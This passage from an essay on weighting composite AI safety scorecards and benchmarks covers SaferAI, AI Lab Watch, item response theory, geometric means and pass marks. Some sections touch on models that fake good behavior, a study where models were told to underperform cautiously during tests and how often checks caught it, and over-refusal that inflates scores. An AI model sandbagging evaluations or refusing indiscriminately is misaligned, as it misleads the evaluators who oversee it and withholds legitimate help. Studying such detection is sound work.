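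| Feeding red-team findings into risk models | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6% |
| Reporting risks to outsiders | 25% × 5% × 33% | 0.4% |

A company that went from zero to full marks on using its red-team findings would gain 0.6 points out of 100. Rounding could hide that gain, although it is more than half of the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some of these shares probably reflect the shape of the tree more than anyone's view of importance. External auditors count for nearly three times as much as an executive risk officer, only because audit and advice have the same weight but audit has two indicators and advice has six. An explanation of why a company ignores certain risks counts for one and a half times as much as a policy to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. Few experts would likely choose that ratio if they saw the two side by side. Builders who use nested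 weights could catch such results by checking the multiplied shares before grading.

One rule makes the weights depend on the company. The score for containment (keeping a model secure against theft or escape) is normally a weighted average, with 60% for defining the measures precisely and 40% for proof that they are sufficient. If a company's score for outside verification of the measures is higher than this average, it replaces the average. Outside verification therefore has either all of the weight in the containment score or none. Stelling and colleagues use such rules where companies can reach the same goal in different ways.

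### AI Lab Watch's categories

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, gives unequal weights at the top level too. AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories in July of that year:

| Category | Weight | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether its models have dangerous capabilities |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behavior and undermine safety measures |
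| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop users from causing a catastrophe |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect its models and code from the most capable attackers |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | Report incidents, risks and capabilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon |

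The weights reflect both how important a category currently is for safety and how much its criteria reveal about a company. A reader can't tell these apart in the published number. Planning may have a weight of 6% because Stein-Perlman thinks it matters less than the rest, or because public documents say little about how well a company plans. Someone who agrees about the importance of planning but has better evidence would want to raise the weight but wouldn't know by how much. Publishing the two judgments separately would solve this.

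Scheming has the second-largest weight but, like existential safety in the AI Safety Index, it does little to separate companies. In July 2025 its scores ranged only from 2% to 8%, which made a difference of at most 1.3 points in the total, compared with 9.5 points for safety research.

Stein-Perlman calls the weights "largely judgment calls." In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman admits to not feeling great about the numbers and describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing, and better than any substitute then available, because they convey real information that a more cautious design would leave out. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question because the value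 of a point depends on what a company has to do to earn it.

The heaviest category has 4.5 times the weight of the lightest, which seems modest if some failures could be thousands of times worse than others. But both scorecards already give most minor harms a weight of zero by leaving them out. SaferAI grades plans for catastrophic risks, and AI Lab Watch covers extreme ones. The AI Safety Index includes current harms and gives them the same weight as existential safety, one sixth of the total each. A builder's choice of what to include probably shows their priorities more strongly than any of the percentages.

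### Importance and rates of exchange

A weighted sum treats its weights as rates of exchange, even when they are based on stated importance. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, find this mistake in most composite scores. They argue that importance belongs to the thing being measured, while a weight in a sum depends on how the builder measures it.

Their example is a sustainability index whose builder would accept losing one percentage point of protected species in return for €100 million more GDP. With GDP in euros, species need 100 million times the weight of GDP. If the builder switches to GDP per head in a country of a million people, the same trade is one point for €100 and the ratio of the weights drops to 100, even though the builder's opinion of species and GDP hasn't changed. Putting the indicators on a common scale doesn't remove the problem,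 because the right weights then depend on the range of the data.

As a remedy, Munda and Nardo endorse the trade-off method, which derives weights from the trade-offs an expert would accept rather than from judgments of importance. Suppose one model refuses 95% of requests for help with biological weapons and avoids offensive language in 80% of tests. A second model refuses 94% of the weapons requests and otherwise differs only on language. How well must it do on language to be equally good overall? If the expert from the earlier example answers 100%, one point on weapons is worth 20 on language. If the same expert would trade one point on weapons for four on honesty, and the weights must add up to 1, then weapons refusal gets 77%, honesty 19% and language 4%. The pairwise comparisons gave 64%, 26% and 10%, and the expert could sincerely hold both sets of views.

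The trade-off method requires exact scores on a scale where equal distances mean equal amounts, and Munda and Nardo concede that composite scores rarely meet this requirement. SaferAI's grades don't meet it, because they convert verbal descriptions into numbers, with 10% for "barely acknowledged," 25% for "partially addressed" and 50% for "moderately addressed." A different conversion would change every trade-off even if the weights stayed the same.

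Builders can still use trades to check weights they obtained another way. Under SaferAI's weights, a company can lose 15 points on its policy for halting development, gain 10 on justifying the risks it leaves out, and keep roughly the same total. An expert who finds that unacceptable should change one of the weights or reject adding up the scores.

### When experts disagree

Informed people who set weights by importance arrive at quite different numbers. Transparency makes up about 1% of SaferAI's total, while sharing risk information makes up 8% of AI Lab Watch's and information sharing makes up 17% of the AI Safety Index. The categories do not match exactly, and SaferAI also rewards openness elsewhere, such as when a company publishes its risk models. Even so, a company that improves its reporting will gain far more on one scorecard than on another.

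Averaging can conceal such disagreement. If half of a panel wants 80/20 and the other half wants 20/80, the average is 50/50, and the published weights look like a consensus that the parts are equally important. The weights then depend on who is on the panel. Adding a few people who work on biological weapons will raise the weight for that risk, and adding people who work on discrimination will lower it. Publishing each expert's answers alongside the average would at least let readers see the disagreement.

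Publishing reasons for the weights would help as well. In its *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, the European Commission advises builders to consider whether they can communicate the weights to their audience. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions to accompany their grades, covering all 780 pairs of company and indicator. A sentence or two of reasoning for each weight would give critics a specific claim to dispute, such as that audits prevent more harm than a risk officer does.

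Another reply is to ask more people. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their indicators cover practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. That support is a good reason to include the practices, but it does not show how to weight them. Experts can agree unanimously that companies should do two things and still disagree about which matters more. Basing weights on a survey would require asking respondents what trade-offs they would accept between practices, or at least having them divide a limited number of points among them.

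The OECD adds that asking experts, citizens and politicians works when a country has a clear policy, but that international comparisons often lack one or face several that conflict. AI scorecards have the same problem because they compare companies from several countries. Stelling and colleagues mention that builders could align the indicators with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That would give the choice of indicators a public basis, but a list of duties still needs weights. Where the weights depend on values, builders could poll the public, which the OECD describes as easy and inexpensive.

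### Choosing weights after seeing the results

Unequal weights also give authors, even honest ones, more room to steer a ranking. If a respected company comes sixth, they may look again at their weights and find a good argument for changing one, but they will probably leave the weights alone if the ranking looks right. Each change has a reason, but the final order still moves toward what the authors expected.

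Fixing the weights before grading prevents this, and SaferAI's scorecard shows why it matters. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. SaferAI already gave each of the four domains 25% on the July 2025 sheets, which grade five other companies, and it hasn't changed the weights within risk identification and risk analysis since. This is some evidence that the weights weren't chosen to favor G42. Fixed weights can't remove every advantage, though, because people who know the indicators also know what a good framework should contain.

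Builders have to fix the scoring standards as well as the weights. In July 2025 a company earned credit for defining the level it would tolerate for most risks. The later version requires this for all risks, so the standard became stricter even though the indicator's weight did not change. Builders who normalize test results also have to fix the ends of the scale, or the trade-offs their weights imply will still depend on the results.

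Weights that never change can stop reflecting what matters most. The OECD considers constant weights appropriate for following the same indicators over time, but thinks they should change when the purpose is to set priorities. AI Lab Watch weights categories by their current importance, so its weights ought to change as the risks do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, announced such a revision for RiskRubric, a risk score for AI. It lowered the weight of security from 25% to 20%, and those of reliability and privacy from 20% to 16%. It also replaced a category for reputation with one for whether an AI service stays within its assigned scope, because the old category had mixed the vendor's record with the model's behavior. The weights it gave the other categories leave 16% for the new one, up from 5% for reputation. When publishers make such changes, they can recalculate the previous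 round with the new weights so that readers can see which changes in rank come from the models and which from the revision.

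## The case for weights taken from the data

Experts disagree about weights, and authors who choose their own can steer a ranking without meaning to. Some builders therefore calculate the weights from the scores. Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, class weights from statistics as objective and weights from stakeholders as subjective. Defenders of statistical weights say that they keep personal preference out of the score and, more convincingly, that they stop a builder from counting the same thing twice.

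### Principal components

*Chapter 5 Principal Component Analysis*, from an online manual on composite indicators, describes a technique that turns correlated indicators into new variables that do not correlate with one another. The builder standardizes the indicators, puts their correlations in a table R, and looks for the weighted sum with the largest variance, given that the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. Those coefficients, v, solve

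Rv = λv

which is the same kind of equation as in the analytic hierarchy process. The weighted sum is the first principal component, and λ is its variance. The next component has the largest variance of any sum that does not correlate with the first, and so on. With n indicators, the variances of all the components add up to n.

To get weights, builders usually keep only the components with a variance above 1, which carry more information than a single standardized indicator. A common method uses the squared coefficients as weights within each component, then weights each component in proportion to the variance it explains. *Chapter 6 Weights*, from the same manual, recommends principal components because they reduce the risk of bias from experts' views.

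Suppose an index has two jailbreak tests that correlate at 0.8 and an honesty test that correlates at 0.1 with each of them. The three principal components have variances of 1.82, 0.98 and 0.20. Only the first exceeds the cutoff of 1, and using it alone gives each jailbreak test about 49% of the weight and honesty 3%. This makes the double counting worse, because a component has a large variance when several indicators measure the same thing. If the builder also keeps the second component, which misses the cutoff by 0.02, honesty's weight rises to 36%.

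The method would change little in the AI Safety Index. Scores in the six domains correlate so closely that the first component explains at least 87% of the variance, and its weights would be close to equal.

### CRITIC

CRITIC, short for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", favors indicators that differ from the rest. The builder puts every indicator on a min-max scale, then calculates its standard deviation σ and its correlation r with each of the others. The weight of indicator j is proportional to

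Cⱼ = σⱼ × Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ)

An indicator thus gets more weight if it varies more and if it overlaps less with the others. Suppose all three tests in the example above have the same spread. Each jailbreak test then gets (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.1) = 1.1, and the honesty test gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Dividing by the total of 4.0 gives the weights in the last row.

| Method | Each jailbreak test | Honesty test |
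|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% |
| Principal components, keeping one | 49% | 3% |
| Principal components, keeping two | 32% | 36% |
| CRITIC | 27.5% | 45% |

The weight of honesty ranges from 3% to 45%, although every row uses the same data. CRITIC gives honesty more weight than a single principal component does, so builders can still apply their personal preferences through their choice of method.

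CRITIC also can't distinguish an indicator that measures something new from random noise. If random numbers with the same spread replaced the honesty scores, they would correlate with neither jailbreak test and would still get about 45% of the weight. Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific Character of Objective Methods for Determining Weights of Criteria*, likewise concludes that CRITIC and similar formulas are sometimes incorrect.

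*Benchmark Health Index*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers a rare direct comparison between CRITIC and equal weights. It ranks 158 benchmarks, rather than models, using results that developers reported for 117 models. Each benchmark's score has three parts: how well the benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely developers of capable models use it. CRITIC gave these parts weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%, so close to equal that the comparison could hardly show a large difference.

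Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the models' results, or removed some of the models, then checked how well the new ranking of benchmarks matched the original. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Disturbance | CRITIC | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Heavy noise (standard deviation 0.20) | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| 10% of models removed | 0.991 | 0.991 |
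| 30% of models removed | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 60% of models removed | 0.926 | 0.930 |

CRITIC did slightly better under noise, but equal weights did slightly better when most of the models were missing. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe CRITIC as consistently more stable in both tests. Stability is also a weak reason to prefer a set of weights, because a score based on one precisely measured but trivial indicator would be very stable.

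The index still depends on its builders' judgment. Zhu and colleagues chose to base the score for room to improve 80% on current difficulty and 20% on a forecast, because short-term forecasts are uncertain. They also ignore any gap between models of less than 2% of a benchmark's range. With a 5% threshold, the CRITIC weight for separating models would rise from 33% to 39%.

### Item response theory and eight safety benchmarks

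Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with individual questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, the probability is 50%. When θ is one unit above b, the probability is 88% if the question's discrimination a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5, so a question with higher discrimination separates models more sharply. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the table of answers.

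Once the discriminations and difficulties are fixed, the estimate of a model's ability depends on its answers only through the weighted sum Σ aⱼxⱼ, where the weight aⱼ is the discrimination of item j, and xⱼ is 1 for a rewarded answer and 0 otherwise.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and up to 192 language models. They collected one answer per question from each available model and graded it by the benchmark's own method. Within every benchmark, the questions' discriminations varied roughly tenfold, so some questions counted about ten times as much as others.

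Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations, on the 134 models with a valid grade on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Some statistical criteria did not favor three factors, and the researchers consider only the existence of at least two firmly established.

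| Benchmark | Behavior it rewards | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
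| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Text matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so including both in an average counts much the same behavior twice. Strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but is almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

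The benchmarks' descriptions would not have revealed these groups. Five of the eight are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, but scores on Do-Not-Answer correlated more closely with those on TruthfulQA, and scores on AdvBench with those on Health-ORSC. This is good evidence that builders should check correlations before sorting indicators into domains.

However, the groups may partly reflect how the answers were graded. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the strictness group, and text matching graded only the two in the contextual-harm group. Benchmarks can correlate because their graders make similar mistakes. Grading all eight with the same method would help show how much of the pattern comes from the tested models' behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

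The study also found a lot of repetition within the benchmarks. Three sets of 25 questions, chosen for how well they separate models, ranked new models much as the full benchmarks did. The correlations were 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so selecting the questions this way made a large difference only for truthfulness.

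Any deception in the scores carries over to weights calculated from them. To study such deception, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with unusual caution during a test. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This check flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category, but 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout. It also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Comparing each model with its own earlier ability raised detection to at least 94%, although models trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

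### When benchmarks pull in opposite directions

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate with OR-Bench-Hard scores at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 45% and answers 90%. Both average 67.5, so the average doesn't show the largest difference between them, which is how readily they refuse requests.

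The same happens across a whole set of models. If two standardized scores correlate at −0.77, their average has only about a third of the standard deviation of either score. Random error does not cancel in this way, so it makes up a larger share of the variation in the average.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a kind of average they call incoherent. They used 25 selected questions to predict how new models would rank on the full average, and the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96.

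But the reversed average measures strictness, and few people want a model that refuses everything. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones averages 87.5 on the original scale, well above the strict and permissive models. The original average rewards the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is probably closer to what a publisher wants, though this ability is harder to measure with a few questions. A publisher can see the conflict in the correlations but can't use them to decide which of the two scores to publish.

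They do show that the mix of benchmarks matters. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, mainly penalizes refusing harmless ones. If a model gained 10 points on each of those five and lost 30 on OR-Bench-Hard, its plain average across all eight would rise by 2.5 points if nothing else changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise such a score by refusing indiscriminately.

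### Letting each model have its best weights

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each country, company or model the weights that give it the highest score. *An Introduction to 'Benefit of the Doubt' Composite Indicators* (Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues, 2007) explains the reasoning with countries. When nobody knows the right weights, a country's strengths may reveal its priorities. If a country still scores badly under the weights that suit it best, unfavorable weights can't explain the result.

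Let yᵢ(c) be the score of model c on test i. The computer solves a separate problem for each model:

maximize Σ wᵢyᵢ(c)

subject to Σ wᵢyᵢ(j) ≤ 1 for every model j, and wᵢ ≥ 0

Under the first constraint, no model may score above 1 with the weights chosen for c. This sets the scale, so the weights don't have to add up to 1. A score of 1 means no other model does better under those weights.

Suppose X scores 80 and 40 on two tests, Y scores 50 and 60, and Z scores 40 and 30. With all the weight on the first test, at 1/80 per point, X gets 80/80 = 1 and Y gets only 0.63. With all the weight on the second, at 1/60 per point, Y also gets 1. Z does best with weights of 1/140 and 3/280 per point, which bring both X and Y to the limit of 1 and give Z 40/140 + 90/280 = 0.61. Scaled to add up to 100%, those weights are 40% and 60%. They give X and Y 56 points each and Z 34, which is 61% of 56.

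Z's result shows that no weights could put it first, which was already clear because X and Y both dominate it. The method also rules out models that no single rival dominates. A model with scores of 60 and 45 beats Y on the first test and X on the second, but its best score is 0.91. X beats it whenever the first test has more than 20% of the weight, and Y beats it whenever that test has less than 60%, so at least one of them beats it under any weights.

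Changing the unit of measurement does not affect the result, since the weights adjust to compensate, but other changes of scale do. For example, min-max scaling would turn both of Z's scores into 0 and reduce its total from 0.61 to 0.

The method is less useful for choosing a winner, because many candidates may tie for first. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2006), in *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis*, tried it on the eight indicators of the technological achievement index for 23 countries. Eight countries got the top score of 1, and 63.5% of all the weights were zero. Singapore was one of the eight, and 85% of its score came from exports of medium- and high-technology products.

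To prevent this, Cherchye and colleagues took budget allocations from 21 experts and required each indicator's share of a country's total to lie between the lowest and highest shares the experts gave it. Only four countries then scored 1, and Singapore fell to 0.143. Minimum shares can greatly lower the score of a candidate with one weak result. If a model scores 2 on a test that must supply at least a tenth of its total, each point on that test must supply at least a twentieth. Under the same weights, a rival scoring 80 would earn at least four times the model's total from that test alone. Since no rival's total may exceed 1, the model can't score above 0.25.

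The reasoning behind the method is also less convincing for AI companies than for countries. A government may have good reasons to put schools ahead of patents. A company that neglects existential safety may well have revealed its priorities, but the public has no reason to grade the company by those priorities.

### What variation and correlation leave out

A rare but serious failure may get little weight because most models do not show it. Suppose 19 of 20 models always refuse to help with a biological weapon and one always helps, while the models split evenly between passing and failing a test of polite tone. On a min-max scale, the standard deviation is 0.22 for the weapons test and 0.51 for the politeness test. If these are the only two tests, CRITIC gives 30% of the weight to weapons and 70% to politeness.

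If all 20 models helped with the weapon, their scores on that test would have no spread, so the test would get no weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all models did equally well or badly. That makes sense for telling models apart, but a reader who is asking whether any of them is safe needs to know about failures they all share.

The other methods can miss such a failure too. Principal component weights don't depend on the spread, but the builder may drop the component that captures a failure unrelated to the other indicators. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting can give the weapons test a weight of zero for the one dangerous model.

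Weights taken from data also change when the data does. If a model with scores of 90 and 70 joined X, Y and Z, their best possible scores would fall to 0.89, 0.86 and 0.44, and X and Y would no longer tie. Cherchye and colleagues found that removing Japan from the technology index with expert bounds raised the scores of 13 other countries. A developer's safety score could change because a competitor released a model.

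Company rankings also include too few companies to estimate correlations well. If nine companies are treated as a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.5 between two domains is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.87, so CRITIC weights based on it would be largely guesswork. The 134 models in the benchmark study give much firmer estimates, though many come from the same developers and probably share training methods and data.

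Even perfect estimates of correlation would not show which behaviors matter more morally. Suppose resistance to weapons requests and avoidance of insults correlate at 0.95. The weights then hardly affect the ranking, for the reasons defenders of equal weights give. But if a new training method improved one behavior and worsened the other, the weights would matter a great deal, and the old correlation would not help anyone decide which failure is worse.

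### Using data to find redundancy

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that data should inform the weights. People can decide how much refusal and truthfulness matter, while correlations show which benchmarks measure each of them. In its pocket guide, the European Commission tells builders to match the weights to the goals of the index and to consider whether correlations should affect them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately, justify the weights in any total, and check whether a new benchmark adds anything.

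A builder could apply this to the eight benchmarks by treating HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB as one group. In a plain average, these three get 37.5% of the weight and OR-Bench-Hard gets 12.5%. A builder who thinks refusing harmful requests matters as much as answering harmless ones could instead give the group and OR-Bench-Hard 25% each, leaving half for the other four benchmarks. That split is still a value judgment, but it doesn't depend on how many similar tests researchers have published.

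SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are also only partly redundant, since a correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variance in one unexplained by the other. Before dropping either, the builder of a composite score should look at the models on which they disagree, because a model that scores as safe on one and dangerous on the other may have a weakness that the average would hide.

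## The case against letting strengths offset failures

A weighted sum lets a company make up for a failure in one area with high scores elsewhere, whatever the weights. Some critics reject this trade altogether. A model that helps people make biological weapons does not become less dangerous when its developer publishes more about it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats whether two scores share a scale and whether a gain on one may make up for a loss on the other as separate questions. In its example of AI used for legal research, a high score on quantitative questions does not make up for a citation that nobody can trace.

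Suppose model P scores 90 for transparency, 90 for honesty and 10 for refusing to help with weapons, while model Q scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, P ranks first by 63.3 to 60. The index's designer can put Q first by giving weapons refusal more than 37.5% of the weight. But two other models might score 90 on everything except honesty or transparency, where they score 10. No set of weights can rank Q above all three of these uneven models, because each category would need more than 37.5% and the total would exceed 100%.

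Long lists of indicators make this problem worse. SaferAI gives 3.3% of its total score to having a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, so a company with no such policy and full marks on everything else would score about 97%.

### Means that punish a weak part

The strictest alternative is the minimum, which takes a model's lowest score as its total. The geometric mean is a compromise that multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

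G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With three equally weighted scores, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does but less than taking the minimum.

| Rule | P (90, 90, 10) | Q (60, 60, 60) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 | P |
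| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 | Q |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 | Q |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | Q |

All four belong to a family called generalized means:

M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The builder's choice of the exponent p determines how much strengths can offset failures. It is 1 for the arithmetic mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches negative infinity. P and Q tie when p is about 0.79, so lowering p only slightly from 1, to just below that value, puts Q first.

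In a weighted sum, a point on one part is always worth the same number of points on another. Under a geometric mean, a point on part i is worth (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ) points on part j, so the rate depends on the model's own scores. P scores 90 on honesty and 10 on weapons refusal, so a small gain on weapons refusal is worth nine times as much as the same gain on honesty. The ratio would fall to 3 if P's weapons-refusal score rose to 30, and it is 1 for Q.

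Corrente and colleagues point out that geometric means still allow compensation. P would overtake Q if its weapons score rose from 10 to 27, even though few people would call 27 adequate protection.

### What happens at zero

A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. If the AI Safety Index took the geometric mean of its letter grades, at least the six companies with an F (0 points) for existential safety would tie at zero, whatever their grades in the other five domains.

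Builders often avoid this by replacing each zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number can then decide the ranking. Suppose one company earns a B (3 points) in five domains and an F in the sixth, while another earns a D (1 point) in all six. If 0.01 replaces the F, the first company leads 1.16 to 1. If 0.001 replaces it, the second leads 1 to 0.79. With a small enough replacement, the score depends mostly on how many Fs each company has.

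The same problem affects *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), which recalculated a score of general intelligence that averages ten abilities, such as mathematics, memory and vision. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a zero for storing long-term memories, which Fourati replaced with a millionth of full marks. This gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58. Replacing the zero with a hundredth of full marks would have given a geometric mean of about 39. Fourati's preferred score averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 a 24, but also depends on the replacement.

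### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme made the best-known switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, in its Human Development Index. The index ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with income entered as a logarithm.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who worked in the office that switched to the geometric mean, explain in *Measuring Wellbeing* that they wanted to stop a country from fully making up for a low result in one dimension with a high result in another. Access to education, for example, means little to someone who is starving. A technical advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying every country's score in one dimension by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on where the builder sets the top of a scale, though it depends heavily on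 where the builder sets the bottom.

Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's average income was $176, just above the $163 that counted as zero, so its income score was about 0.01 and a tiny gain in income had a large effect on its index.

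Rodríguez, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the United Nations team that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of a year of life. Rodríguez also defended the principle behind the change, arguing that a country should give health more priority after an HIV epidemic than before, but that under the old formula the value of better health did not depend on how bad health was.

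Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, accepted that the old formula was flawed but thought the geometric mean was the wrong fix. Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which gives each part diminishing returns and then adds the parts up. One version averages the square roots of the scores. It ranks a model with scores of 60, 60 and 60 above one with 90, 90 and 10, and a single zero doesn't reduce the total to zero, since 90, 90 and 0 rank equal to 40, 40 and 40. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings.

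Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, recommended going back to the arithmetic mean, partly because under the geometric mean a country with a zero in one dimension gets no credit for progress in the others. Anand also cites a later calculation by Ravallion that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

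Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, answered that any index that prioritizes a country's worst dimension has to react strongly to low values. Zero should therefore mark conditions so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Illiteracy doesn't meet that standard, so Fleurbaey suggests that zero years of school should not score zero on education.

Counting an F for existential safety as zero before multiplying the grades makes sense only if that F makes a company's other grades irrelevant. In that case, six companies tied at zero is the right result. Otherwise, the F should be worth more than zero.

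Ravallion's objection also applies to AI companies. Suppose a company scores 80 for weapons safeguards and 2 for transparency. If it gained one point on transparency and lost 26 on safeguards, its equally weighted geometric mean would rise slightly, since 3 × 54 is more than 2 × 80. This mean is most sensitive to the lowest score, which may not measure the part of safety that prevents a catastrophe.

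### Pass marks

The builder can protect the critical parts of a composite score by setting a pass mark for each in advance. A model that scores below any pass mark fails, however well it does elsewhere. With a pass mark of 50 for weapons refusal, P fails and Q passes. The builder can still use a weighted sum to rank the models that pass.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes such a system for AI that reads invoices and bank statements. Developers usually report the share of characters a system gets wrong, which makes reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 a small error. Lonkar instead uses separate limits on errors in critical fields such as amounts and account identifiers. The user sets these limits before seeing any results, for the same reason that builders should fix their weights before grading.

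Lonkar also requires the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate to be below the limit, because a system that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If a model refuses 100 out of 100 independent dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no failures. Checking whether a model meets a pass mark for a rare catastrophe therefore takes far more testing than ranking models does.

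Some recent proposals for AI use floors or minimums. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the independence of an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor relies on the same AI components as the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an outside party appoints and pays the auditor, the audit gets a 3 on the first question. But if the only evidence is the agent's own account of what it did, the audit gets a 0 on the third question and therefore a 0 overall. With a 3 on the second question, its average would be 2. The minimum seems right here, because even an independent auditor using different AI components can't detect a false record without better evidence.

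*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, applies similar reasoning to the whole industry. It argues that overall security depends greatly on the least protected models and proposes a minimum standard for all models.

### Weights as votes

Munda and Nardo, who object to using judgments of importance as rates of exchange, developed a method in which weights do express importance. In *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009), they compare candidates in pairs. The candidate that does better on an indicator gets that indicator's full weight, regardless of the size of its lead, and tied candidates split the weight. Methods that compare candidates in pairs like this are called outranking methods.

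Suppose three labs have these scores:

| Part | Weight | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 40% | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Governance | 35% | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Transparency | 25% | 50 | 20 | 90 |

A beats B on safeguards and transparency, so it wins by 65% to 35%. B beats C on safeguards and governance, by 75% to 25%. But C beats A on governance and transparency, by 60% to 40%. Each lab beats one rival and loses to the other, which is called a cycle. In the eighteenth century, the French philosopher Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

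Munda and Nardo resolve cycles by adding up the votes for each possible ranking and choosing the ranking with the most. The order A, B, C gets 65 for A over B, 75 for B over C and 40 for A over C, a total of 180. The runner-up, B, C, A, gets 170. A therefore comes first, even though C beats it head to head. A weighted sum would put C first with 56 points, ahead of A with 55 and B with 53.5, because C's 90 on transparency counts in full.

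Removing a lab can change the order of the others. If B dropped out, C would rank above A. The number of possible rankings grows from 6 for three labs to about 479 million for twelve, so long lists require efficient algorithms.

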